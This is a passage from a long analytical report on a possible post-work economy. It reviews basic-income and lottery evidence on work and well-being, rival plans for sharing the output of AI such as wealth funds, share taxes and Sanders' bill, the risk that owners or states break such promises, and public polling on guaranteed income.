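| Winnipeg | −123 (8%) | −144 (26%) |
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −35 (could be chance) | −86 (36%) |

The wives' percentage reductions look large because few wives had jobs to begin with. In New Jersey, husbands worked more than seven times as many hours as their wives. The wives' reductions amount to between one and a half and three hours a week. Riddell and Riddell correctly stress that these effects are much larger than basic income writers usually report, but the table shows nothing like a mass withdrawal from work.

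Their new data also showed gains that the original researchers had barely studied. Two years into the Winnipeg trial, wives in the payment group were 12 percentage points more likely to be satisfied with their marriages than wives in the comparison group, and husbands were 7 points more likely. The payments raised the share of wives satisfied with their husbands' help around the house by about 15 points, from 57 percent in the comparison group. Happiness rose by about 5 points for both sexes. The results come from simple questions asked in one city in the 1970s, but the two groups had answered the marriage and housework questions similarly before the payments began.

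A finding about divorce helped defeat the negative income tax in the United States. In the late 1970s the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that the Seattle and Denver payments had sharply increased marital break-ups among white and black couples. One explanation was that wives could now afford to leave. Politicians concluded that a guaranteed income would break up families. Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker disputed the analysis in 1990, but others defended it.

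Riddell and Riddell found the same increase when they combined the two cities, about 4 percentage points. When they analyzed each city alone, they found 7 points in Seattle and an effect in Denver too small to distinguish from chance. The effect in Winnipeg was close to zero. Seattle is also where random assignment seems to have failed. The whole comparison group joined in December 1970, but half of the payment group joined between August and October 1971, after layoffs at Boeing had pushed local unemployment to 14 percent. Men in the payment group earned far less than those in the comparison group even before the payments started. The Seattle couples may therefore have separated because of the slump. This is a convincing reason to discard the divorce finding, though it doesn't rule out a small effect.

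### Lottery winners

A lottery prize doesn't shrink when the winner earns money, and the winner keeps it for good. Chance decides who wins how much, so researchers can compare people who won large prizes with similar people who won small ones.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners immediately reduced their earnings by a modest amount, and that their earnings did not return to the old level. They calculated that a person who wins 100 kronor at age 20 will earn about 17 kronor less over a lifetime, and a person who wins it at 60 about 4 kronor less. Guido Imbens and colleagues had found a similarly modest response in Massachusetts, where the state paid prizes in yearly instalments and winners earned about 11 cents less for each dollar they received.

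A larger American study found a much bigger drop in earnings. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues used tax records to estimate that lottery winners earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. Vivalt and colleagues, whose own trial is described later, note that about half of this drop came from people who stopped working, compared with 40 percent in Sweden over five years.

Part of the gap between 52 cents and the smaller figures may come from how researchers convert a lump sum into yearly income. To compare a prize with a wage, they have to assume how many years the winner will spread it over. Suppose a woman wins $500,000 and then earns $10,000 a year less. If researchers assume she spreads the prize over twenty years, it counts as $25,000 a year, and she has given up 40 cents of earnings per dollar. Over forty years, it counts as $12,500 a year, and the same drop in earnings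 works out to 80 cents per dollar. Americans who play the lottery may also respond more than Swedes, but the studies don't show how much more.

Psychologists long believed that winning the lottery made little difference to happiness, largely because of a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 winners with 22 other people. In 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a much larger survey, of more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after the draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effect on day-to-day happiness and mental health was smaller. Unemployment, similarly, lowers people's satisfaction with their lives far more than their daily mood. In both cases, people may be judging their circumstances more than reporting how they feel.

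### Finland, Texas and Illinois, and Germany

From 2017 to 2018 Finland paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58. Kela, the agency that ran the trial, notes in *Basic income experiment* (2020) that the payment was unconditional. It replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size, so most recipients were no richer while unemployed, but they kept the money when they found a job.

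Finland's basic income experiment cut the share of a full-time wage that participants lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points, according to *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen, 2021). This should have encouraged them to look for work, but the paper found "minor employment effects at best". The University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results* reports no difference in employment in the first year and six extra days of work in the second. But in 2018, the second year, the government also introduced penalties for unemployed people who were not active enough, which makes that year's result hard to attribute to the basic income.

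Finnish recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group and reported less mental strain, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). Their average life satisfaction was about 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 6.8 for the comparison group. However, only about three in ten recipients and two in ten of the comparison group answered the survey, and nobody had asked them these questions before the trial. Unhappy recipients may have been less likely to reply.

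*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Texas and Illinois that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month and 2,000 received $50. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent. More than 95 percent answered the main surveys, and most agreed to let the researchers see their payroll records.

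Vivalt and colleagues estimated in a January 2026 revision that employment fell by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Household earnings fell by about 28 cents for each dollar received. The estimated fall in employment was 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 using payroll records alone. Payroll records miss gig work, but that explains little of the gap because recipients did not move into gig work. Recipients may have been reluctant to admit in surveys that they weren't working.

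People spent most of the freed time on leisure. They recorded whole days in a phone app, in blocks of fifteen minutes, and the records showed no noticeable increase in childcare, exercise or study. Recipients did not find better jobs either. The researchers tested 35 features of job quality, from pay to the fairness of the boss, and could rule out even small improvements. This counts against a common argument for basic income, that people who can afford to wait will find work that suits them. More leisure is still a gain, and a post-work economy would be meant to provide it.

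Two groups read the results for young adults differently. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from CBPP, a Washington think tank that supports income support, reports that recipients in their twenties worked almost two hours less a week and spent most of that time on education. Vivalt and colleagues found no statistically reliable effect on enrolment in this group. They had planned to compare age groups from the start, so the pattern isn't just a product of searching the data, but it is too weak to support much of an argument.

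In the first year, recipients scored higher on life satisfaction, on satisfaction with things such as their standard of living, and on the balance of good and bad feelings. By the second year the difference was too small to tell from chance, and by the third it was slightly negative. Stress and mental health also improved at first and then followed the same course, which a twelve-month trial would have missed.

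A German trial produced the opposite result. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, about 140,000 private donors funded payments of €1,200 a month to 122 people for three years from spring 2021. More than two million people applied, and the comparison group had 1,580 people, according to DW. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann et al., 2025) found no effect on whether people had jobs, and only a small shift to part-time work that could be chance. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler et al., 2025) found large improvements in recipients' mental health, well-being and sense of control over their lives. Recipients gave almost 8 percent of the money to charity, relatives or friends.

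### Why the results differ

Two reviews from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the many smaller American trials. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted 122 trials since 2017. Thirty of them assigned payments at random and published employment results. On average the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four trials with at least 500 recipients they lowered it by 3.2 points.

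Small trials are unreliable here because of chance. The typical one had about 150 recipients and 175 people in its comparison group, and roughly half of them had jobs. With those numbers, chance alone gives the difference in employment a standard error of about

√(0.25/150 + 0.25/175) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. About one trial in twenty would be wrong by more than 11 points even if everything else went perfectly. The results did in fact range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. On average 37 percent of participants also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones whose lives were going well.

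*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income, reviewed more than 40 trials and concluded that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programmes. But the memo includes firsthand reports from participants and trials without random assignment, and many of the programmes ran while employment was recovering nationwide after the pandemic. Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, which is generally sceptical of such payments, but their reading is better supported because they give separate figures for the trials best able to detect an effect.

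Chance could also explain the German result on work. The standard error for weekly hours in the OpenResearch trial was 0.6 hours. If hours varied as much among the Germans as among the Americans, a trial with 122 recipients and 1,580 others would have a standard error of around 1.5 hours, about two and a half times as large. German hours probably varied less, since many of the poorer Americans had no job. Still, the German trial could easily have missed a cut of 1.3 hours. It is good evidence that people don't quit in large numbers, but weak evidence that they don't cut back at all.

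Other differences come from what the trials changed. Finland's trial gave recipients a reason to take a job but little extra money, so a drop in work would have been surprising. The negative income tax gave families money but also took back part of what they earned, and it reduced work more than most later trials did. The American payments of 2020 to 2023 only added income, and recipients in Texas cut back on work more than those in Illinois. Living costs are lower in Texas, other benefits are less generous, and employment was growing faster, so a person who left a job could expect to find another.

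It is harder to explain why the gain in well-being lasted in Germany and faded in America. The pandemic may have made the money unusually welcome in the first year, but it affected both countries. The prospect of losing the payments can't be the main reason either, because the American gain had gone by the second year and the repeated reminders that the payments would stop came in the third. Savings are one plausible explanation, since the Germans put some of the money aside, while the Americans spent nearly all of theirs and ended with little more wealth than the comparison group. Another is that the payments were larger relative to income in Germany, where €1,200 was between 46 and 109 percent of a single person's previous monthly income, a bigger increase than the average American household received. No one has tested either explanation.

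### From the trials to a post-work economy

All these payments were temporary or too small to replace a job, apart from the larger lottery prizes. A thirty-year-old who receives $12,000 a year for three years gets $36,000, but she would get $420,000 if the payments continued until she was 65. Leaving a career would be rash for $36,000 and more reasonable for $420,000, so the trials may understate how much less people would work under a permanent scheme. However, the American recipients spent the money as it came, so they planned less carefully than this calculation assumes. They did take the end date into account, since they looked harder for jobs in the last year and the gap in employment narrowed.

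Existing permanent payments haven't reduced work much. Corinth and Mayhew cite research on Alaska's yearly oil payments, for which Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect on employment, though another study found a modest reduction. Parents in the Eastern Cherokee community, who receive a share of casino profits, worked no less than before. Alaska's payment was $1,606 in 2019, too little to live on, and even the $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois was below the American poverty line for a single adult. We may learn little from payments this small about what people would do with one that covered a decent life. Lottery winners come closest to having such an income, and most of those surveyed kept working, though they still lived among people who had to work.

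Nearly all the evidence is limited because it comes from people whose friends still had to work. A woman in Dallas who receives $1,000 a month can't spend a Tuesday with friends who are at work. Mincome is a rare exception, because everyone in the small town of Dauphin could apply. David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated in 2017 that the share of people in the labour force there fell by about 11 percentage points, far more than in the trials of scattered households. They attributed nearly a third of the fall to living in a town where others had the same guarantee. Dauphin is only one town and was not chosen at random, but the result is what one would expect if leisure is worth more in company.

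The trials also did not raise taxes on the recipients' neighbours, because governments or donors paid for them. People who kept working would have to fund a universal scheme unless machines produced enough to cover it, and higher taxes might lead them to work less too. No trial removed jobs either, so recipients who wanted work could look for it. The trials therefore offer some evidence about a society where jobs are optional, but almost none about one where machines have replaced them all.

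Marienthal is the only one of these cases in which nearly everybody had lost their work, and the result was apathy. But the villagers were poor, and their society still expected them to have jobs. If much of the harm from unemployment comes from that expectation, being without work might do less harm in a post-work economy, where the expectation could disappear.

Some evidence suggests that the expectation to work accounts for a good part of the unhappiness of unemployment. Andrew Clark found in 2003, using a British survey that followed the same people for years, that unemployed people suffered less when their partner or many people in their region were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found that Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement became considerably more satisfied, though their income and daily lives barely changed, while people who retired from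 a job did not. The simplest explanation is that retired people are no longer failing to do what others expect.

Most of the retirees had worked for decades, so their neighbours accepted that they no longer worked. Younger people without jobs would not be accepted in the same way unless most people changed their minds about work, and three years of payments in America did not have that effect on recipients. *Key Findings*, published by OpenResearch, which ran the trial, reports that recipients came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society. They also thought less of people who don't work, according to Vivalt and colleagues. Perhaps recipients wanted to show that they weren't living off others, which would mean that the stigma of not working still affected them during the trial.

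## Who would own the machines: rival plans and whether promises would be kept, 2015 to 2026

Donors and governments paid for the cash trials, so nobody running them had to work out where the money would come from if most people stopped earning. In a post-work economy, the money would have to come from the output of machines that somebody owns. Since 2015, socialists, technology founders and a US senator have published plans for sharing that output.

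### Plans from the left

In *Inventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams demand full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. They would pay for the basic income with taxes on wealth, inheritance and carbon, and with cuts to military spending. They expect it to speed up automation, because employers buy machines when labour becomes expensive. Lafargue made the same argument for shorter hours.

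The British writer Aaron Bastani, in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), expects solar power, cultured meat and minerals from asteroids to make energy, food and materials very cheap. He distrusts basic income because people would still have to buy what they need from private firms. He would rather the state provided free housing, transport, education and health care, and local councils gave their contracts to worker-owned businesses.

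The economic historian Aaron Benanav objects in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) that writers like these skip the question of who controls production. If a government taxed owners heavily to fund a generous income, the owners would still decide whether to build the next factory. If they stopped investing, output and tax revenue would fall, and the government would have to back down. Benanav therefore wants people to take over production together and share out the necessary work, whether or not the machines arrive.

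The objection is stronger against Srnicek and Williams, whose basic income plan depends on taxing firms that other people run. Bastani's worker-owned businesses would control some production, but he doesn't explain how they would come to own data centres and robot factories. Benanav also argued that slow growth explained weak demand for labour better than technology did. Machines can do far more now than when he wrote, which weakens that claim, but his point about investment doesn't depend on it.

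### Altman's yearly payment

Founders of technology companies have mostly proposed to leave the companies in private hands and give everyone a share of their value. In the essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) predicted that AI would shift power from labour to capital, and concluded that governments should tax capital. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5 percent of their market value in new shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in dollars. An American Equity Fund would distribute all the shares and dollars to citizens over 18.

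Altman started from $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of private land, and assumed that both would double in ten years. He then took off 15 percent, because investors pay less for assets that carry a new tax:

companies and land after ten years = 2 × ($50 trillion + $30 trillion) = $160 trillion

value after the 15 percent fall = 0.85 × $160 trillion = $136 trillion

yearly tax = 0.025 × $136 trillion = $3.4 trillion

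payment per adult = $3.4 trillion ÷ 250 million = $13,600

Altman put the payment at about $13,500, a little more than the 2021 poverty guideline for a single American. Without the doubling, at 2021 values, it would be $6,800. The calculation also counts every company, although small ones would be exempt. Altman thought the payment would buy much more than it seems to, because AI would make most things cheaper.

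Under Altman's plan, about $8,500 of the payment would arrive as shares and $5,100 as cash. Someone with no other income would have to sell the shares to buy food, and the buyers would mostly be people with money to spare. Altman would forbid citizens to sell or borrow against their future payments, but they could sell shares they had already received. Ownership could therefore return to the wealthy, and the yearly tax would have to keep redistributing it.

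### What founders and AI companies have offered since

Altman's later ideas came closer to giving people ownership of AI itself. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he suggested that everyone might receive a slice of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, to use, sell or give away. In July 2025 he told the comedian Theo Von that people would rather have a share in what AI creates than a monthly payment. A slice of computing power would be unusual property, though, because it would exist only on machines that someone else runs.

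Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, told a Paris technology conference in May 2024 that in a good future probably nobody would have a job and everyone would have a "universal high income". In November 2025 he predicted that work would be optional within ten to twenty years, like growing vegetables in the garden. He did not explain on either occasion who would pay. If robots made goods almost free, a high income would cost little to provide, but a person with no money still could not buy a flat in central London, because robots can't make more land there. Altman's tax on land at least deals with that problem.

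In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a twelve-page set of proposals it described as "intentionally early and exploratory". The main one is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens. Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the company left politicians and AI companies to work out together how to finance the fund. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* lists other proposals, including higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, taxes related to automated labour, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay.

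In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI, a possible source of money for the fund. Quartz (2026) adds that the other big American AI companies would each contribute 5 percent too, though none had agreed, and that the deal might need an act of Congress.

The offer is much smaller than what Altman proposed in 2021. A company that issued 2.5 percent of its shares to the public every year would have handed over, after ten years,

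1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22 percent

of itself, compared with 5 percent once. The 5 percent would come sooner, and a company can offer it without waiting for a new tax. But it would also give the government a reason to go easy on the companies. Axios points out that officials deciding whether to hold back an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in its release.

Anthropic has been more cautious about what it endorses. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected other people's ideas, such as wealth funds and taxes on computing power, without adopting them. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) ties the policy response to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, the government should give every American an investment account, which it could fund partly with shares in AI companies. At around 10 percent, it should extend unemployment benefits. Basic income and AI wealth funds would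 be considered only if unemployment passed its historical peaks, and Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them.

The accounts would extend a federal scheme that puts $1,000 into an account for children born from 2025 to 2028. That deposit would grow to about $2,400 in eighteen years at a return of 5 percent a year above inflation. Anthropic concedes that such accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon, but proposes starting them now because they need decades to grow.

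Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, goes a little further under his own name in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could pay for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he reports that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The donors decide who benefits from such a pledge, and Amodei himself thinks a problem this large will need government.

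### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. The bill would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund, without payment. According to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper, it covers companies with more than $200 million in revenue from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares could comply by issuing another 100 million to the fund, which would halve each existing investor's percentage stake.

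The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, published a defence of taxes payable in shares. The defence cites a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, explains who would be in charge. A commission of seven, whom the president would nominate from a bipartisan list and the Senate confirm, would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. This goes some way to meet Benanav's objection, because the public would have a say in what the companies do as well as a claim on their profits. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value a year:

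yearly payout = 0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion

payment per person = $350 billion ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,020

The $7 trillion figure is based on current share prices. Altman expected a 2.5 percent annual tax to lower prices by 15 percent, and investors would probably react much more strongly to a one-time loss of half their holdings. Even a 15 percent fall would cut the payment to about $870. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses. That is true in that taxpayers would have put in no money, but the fund would own half the stock, so its payments would fall with the share price.

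Fortune (2026) raises another difficulty, that OpenAI and Anthropic make no profit. A fund that had to pay out 5 percent a year would have to sell some of its shares if they paid no dividends. Selling 5 percent of its holding each year would reduce a 50 percent stake in a company to about 18 percent after twenty years. Profitable companies in the group could cover some of the payout for a while.

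The bill is unlikely to pass, although about seven in ten Americans backed the transfer in a June survey that Schena (2026) cites. By Sanders's valuation, the 5 percent stakes under discussion in July would pay each American about $100 a year if they covered the same companies.

| Plan | Who would own the machines | Who would pay | Who would decide what companies do | What a citizen would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
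| *Inventing the Future*, 2015 | Not settled | Mainly the wealthy, through taxes | Not settled | Basic income and a shorter week |
| *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, 2019 | The state, worker-owned firms and some private firms | Taxpayers | Governments, councils and workers | Free housing, transport, education and health care |
| American Equity Fund, 2021 | Private investors and, increasingly, citizens | Large companies and landowners | Existing managers | About $13,500 a year after ten years |
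| Capital accounts, 2026 | Private investors, with small holdings for citizens | Taxpayers and perhaps AI companies | Existing managers | An investment account |
| Five percent stakes, 2026 | Private investors, with 5 percent in a public fund | AI companies that agree | Existing managers | Perhaps $100 a year |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | Half private investors, half a public fund | Investors in large AI companies | Managers, subject to a public commission's votes | About $1,000 a year |

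### Why owners might break a promise

The commitment problem arises because most of the larger sums in these plans would arrive years from now, after machines had replaced much of the workforce.

A hypothetical factory earns $100 million a year after paying for materials. The workers get $60 million in wages and the owner keeps $40 million. New machines would raise earnings to $150 million and need no workers. The owner offers to pay the workers $70 million a year permanently if they let him install the machines. They would have more money and all their time free, and he would keep $80 million, twice what he makes now.

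To see whether they should believe him, start with a smaller promise he could make today, a Christmas bonus worth $5 million in total. If he doesn't pay it, the workers can strike, and each month without production costs him a twelfth of his $40 million, or about $3.3 million. A strike of two months would cost him $6.7 million, which is more than he saved, so he will probably pay. In general, he has reason to keep his word if

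loss the workers can cause > amount he saves by breaking the promise

Once the machines are running, a strike costs the owner nothing, and breaking the promise saves him $70 million a year. Workers who expect this will oppose the machines while a strike can still hurt him, even though the deal would have left both sides better off.

The owner could give them something harder to take back, such as 47 percent of the shares before the first machine arrives. That would entitle them to 47 percent of any profits he paid out, or about $70 million. But he would still control the company, and could pay himself an enormous salary and declare no dividend. A small public stake without control, such as 5 percent of an AI company, has the same weakness.

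In practice, workers lose their leverage gradually, which gives them time to bargain. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast accepted new cargo-handling machines in exchange for about $29 million from employers, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The employers kept the agreement. But the ports still needed dockworkers, and the union could still shut the ports down, so the case doesn't show what employers would do once they no longer needed workers.

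OpenAI once made a promise closer to the one in the example. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said that anything above that would go to its nonprofit parent, for the benefit of humanity. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the shares. This may have been a good trade for the nonprofit, since profits might never have reached the cap and the shares are worth a great deal now. But the cap mattered most in a future where AI did most of the world's work and earned enormous profits, which is when people without jobs would need the money.

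### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument from employers to governments. They argue that states build schools and roads partly because educated, healthy people produce more and pay more tax. A government funded by oil needs only the wells and the people who run them. Economists call the tendency of mineral-rich countries to grow more slowly and stay poorer than others the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers, and because it won't run out.

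Oil states vary widely in how they share their wealth, however. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share resource money when they fear being overthrown by their people. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would survive advanced AI, which could help a government spot a revolt early and put it down with drones.

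The resource curse is also disputed. The economist Krugman calls it "familiar though controversial". Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the political version may hold only in certain places or periods, such as after the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic.

Some governments share oil money through something like a badly run job guarantee. The Iraqi state employs about 40 percent of the workforce at twice private-sector pay, which Harvard's Belfer Center calls a blunt and inefficient way to distribute oil income. Norway instead saves its oil money in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine treat Norway as an exception because it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. But the United States, where most of the leading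 AI companies are based, was also a democracy long before it had AI, so its future may look more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska, whose oil fund is the model for OpenAI's plan, shows how such a promise can fail in a democracy. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund and forbids politicians to spend the principal. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. An ordinary law, rather than the constitution, set the dividend formula, which gave residents roughly half of the average earnings.

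By 2016 oil prices had collapsed and the state had a large deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula did not bind the state, because the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year like any other spending. Since then legislators have bargained over the amount. The 2025 dividend was $1,000 instead of the roughly $3,800 the old formula would have paid.

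Walker withheld part of the money because the state had schools and police to pay for and no income tax, and he thought the fund would run short if he paid the full amount. But everyone lost the same sum, so a poor family of four gave up about $4,100, as much as a rich one. The constitution protected the fund, which still exists and is worth more than $80 billion, but the payments had no equally strong protection. A wealth fund could therefore remain publicly owned and still pay citizens very little.

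### Votes, shares and public consent

People who can't strike may still be able to protect their income by voting. Retired Americans have no labour to withhold, and in 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled that they have no contractual right to their Social Security pensions. Congress has raised the retirement age and taxed some pensions, but has hardly ever cut what it pays people who have already retired. Retired people vote in large numbers, and younger workers want the same pension later. In a post-work economy, nearly every voter would depend on such payments. This is the best reason to think the commitment problem isn't fatal, although workers have always paid for these pensions.

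Amodei doubts that votes would be enough by themselves. He argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that a few very rich people could come to control policy once that need disappeared. Alaska's experience suggests a less dramatic danger, that legislators will put other spending first. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor after promising to pay the full dividend, but the legislature still didn't pay it.

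Ownership is harder to revoke than a yearly payment. A legislature can cut a dividend by leaving a line out of the budget, but taking shares from millions of people's accounts would need a new law and probably compensation. The investor Scott Stanford prefers shares for this sort of reason, and in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* he complains that every current proposal leaves the stock with the government.

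Giving shares to individuals carries a different risk, which is that they will sell them for too little. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and a few men ended up owning much of the country's industry. When the United States settled the land claims of Alaska Natives in 1971, it avoided this by giving them shares in new regional corporations and restricting their sale. A similar restriction on shares in AI companies would prevent such sales, but it would also stop people from selling in an emergency. Altman also proposed a constitutional amendment that would set the permitted range of his tax. He mainly wanted to stop voters from raising their own payments, but a minimum rate in the same amendment would help protect those payments from cuts.

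Companies also need public consent, because they rely on planning permission for data centres, electricity, government contracts and courts that enforce their patents. Amodei warns other billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". The threat is real, since he also describes a growing public backlash against data centres. But companies need permission most while they are still building, so people who want a share have their strongest position now. Anthropic's framework would allow a basic income or an AI wealth fund to wait until unemployment passes its historical peaks, but by then those people would have lost much of their leverage.

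### Whether workers share the gains now

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to employees as pay and benefits, roughly indicates whether companies are already sharing their gains. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that it was 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. In 1970 it was about 58 percent.

Employees' total income can rise while the labour share falls. If an economy grows from $100 to $110 and the share falls from 51 to 49.6 percent, their income rises from $51 to about $54.60. The figure doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI, because the share was already down to about 53 percent in the mid-2010s. Other explanations include falling union membership and the growing market power of large firms.

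The measure has technical problems too. It counts the pay of chief executives as labour income and leaves out the earnings of the self-employed. Gross income also includes the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment, which nobody can spend on anything else. AI companies buy chips that become obsolete within a few years, so their building boom probably lowers the labour share somewhat without making owners any better off.

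Workers could still share the gains if they owned the companies, through pension funds for example, but few of them own much. Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans hold 93 percent of shares, so most of the income that moves from wages to profits goes to people who were already well off. Taxes don't make up the difference, because the United States taxes wages substantially more heavily than capital. Anthropic concludes in its framework that as income moves from labour to capital, the government collects a shrinking share of a growing economy just as more people need its support.

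## What the public says about basic income, guaranteed jobs and leisure, 1968 to 2026

In a democracy, a plan for sharing the output of machines needs voters' support to last. Pollsters have asked Americans about a guaranteed income since the 1960s, and support has ranged from under 20 percent to over 60 percent, depending on how they asked.

### Income or work in the 1960s

In a 1965 Gallup poll, 19 percent of Americans wanted the government to guarantee every family a minimum annual income "instead of relief and welfare payments", according to Remapping Debate's *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*. In June 1968 Gallup asked about two plans in the same survey. In that survey, 36 percent favoured and 58 percent opposed an income plan, under which the government would pay the difference to any family of four earning less than $3,200 a year. A work plan, which would guarantee every family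 with an employable wage earner enough work to earn $3,200 a year, was favoured by 78 percent and opposed by 18 percent.

A family would end up with the same money under either plan, so the work requirement probably explains most of the 42-point gap. Some respondents may also have thought the work plan cheaper, because a family with nobody fit to work would get nothing from it. Respondents did not have to choose between the plans, and at least 14 percent approved of both, because the 36 percent for the income and the 78 percent for the work add up to 114. When Gallup asked again around the end of the year, 32 percent wanted the income and 79 percent the work.

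In September 1969, the month after Nixon announced his plan for poor families, a Harris poll for *Life* magazine found 51 percent in favour of a federal minimum income of $3,000 for a family of four. Nixon's backing may have changed some minds, but Harris was a different pollster and asked a different question, so it is hard to say how much opinion had moved.

### Europe in 2016 and the United States up to 2020

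The European Social Survey (2018), which interviews representative samples across the continent, first included a question on basic income in its 2016 round. Interviewers described a scheme in which the government pays everyone the same monthly income to cover essential living costs, whether or not they work. Taxes would fund the scheme, and it would replace many other social benefits. Respondents could answer for or against, with no neutral option on the card.

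Support for basic income ran from 33.9 percent in Norway to 80.4 percent in Lithuania, according to the European Social Survey's *Europeans receptive to new welfare policy ideas*, and was lower in the richer countries of northern and western Europe. The wording of the question probably explains part of this. Norwegians who lose their jobs already get generous benefits, so they could lose more than Lithuanians from a scheme that replaced many of those benefits. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN 2018) also urged caution about the results because of the wording. Baranowski and Jabkowski analysed the same data and found that support varied with people's socioeconomic position as well as their region.

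The survey also asked about other reforms, and people in most countries preferred policies that help the unemployed into jobs, such as training. Basic income was the most popular reform only in Lithuania, Russia, Hungary and Slovenia (European Social Survey, 2023).

Switzerland is the only country where the whole electorate has voted on a basic income. In June 2016, 23 percent voted in favor. A few months later, the European Social Survey found that Swiss support was among the lowest in Europe, but still no lower than Norway's 33.9 percent, the lowest figure. The gap between the vote and the survey may be partly because voters and survey respondents are different groups, and partly because the voters had just been through a campaign about what the scheme would cost. In October 2025, voters in Hamburg rejected a proposal for a basic income trial.

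American pollsters in these years mostly asked about basic income as a response to automation. In May 2017 the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 adults to imagine that robots and computers could do many human jobs, and 60 percent favoured a guaranteed income that would meet everyone's basic needs. In the summer of 2020 Pew asked 11,001 adults about giving every adult citizen $1,000 a month, whether or not they worked, and 45 percent were in favour. That question did not mention machines.

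Gallup reported in 2018 that 48 percent of Americans supported a UBI for workers who lose their jobs because of AI, and 52 percent did not. Despite the name, this was not universal, since only those workers would get it. Of the supporters, 80 percent wanted companies to pay higher taxes for it, but only 46 percent would pay more themselves:

supporters willing to pay = 0.48 × 0.46 ≈ 0.22

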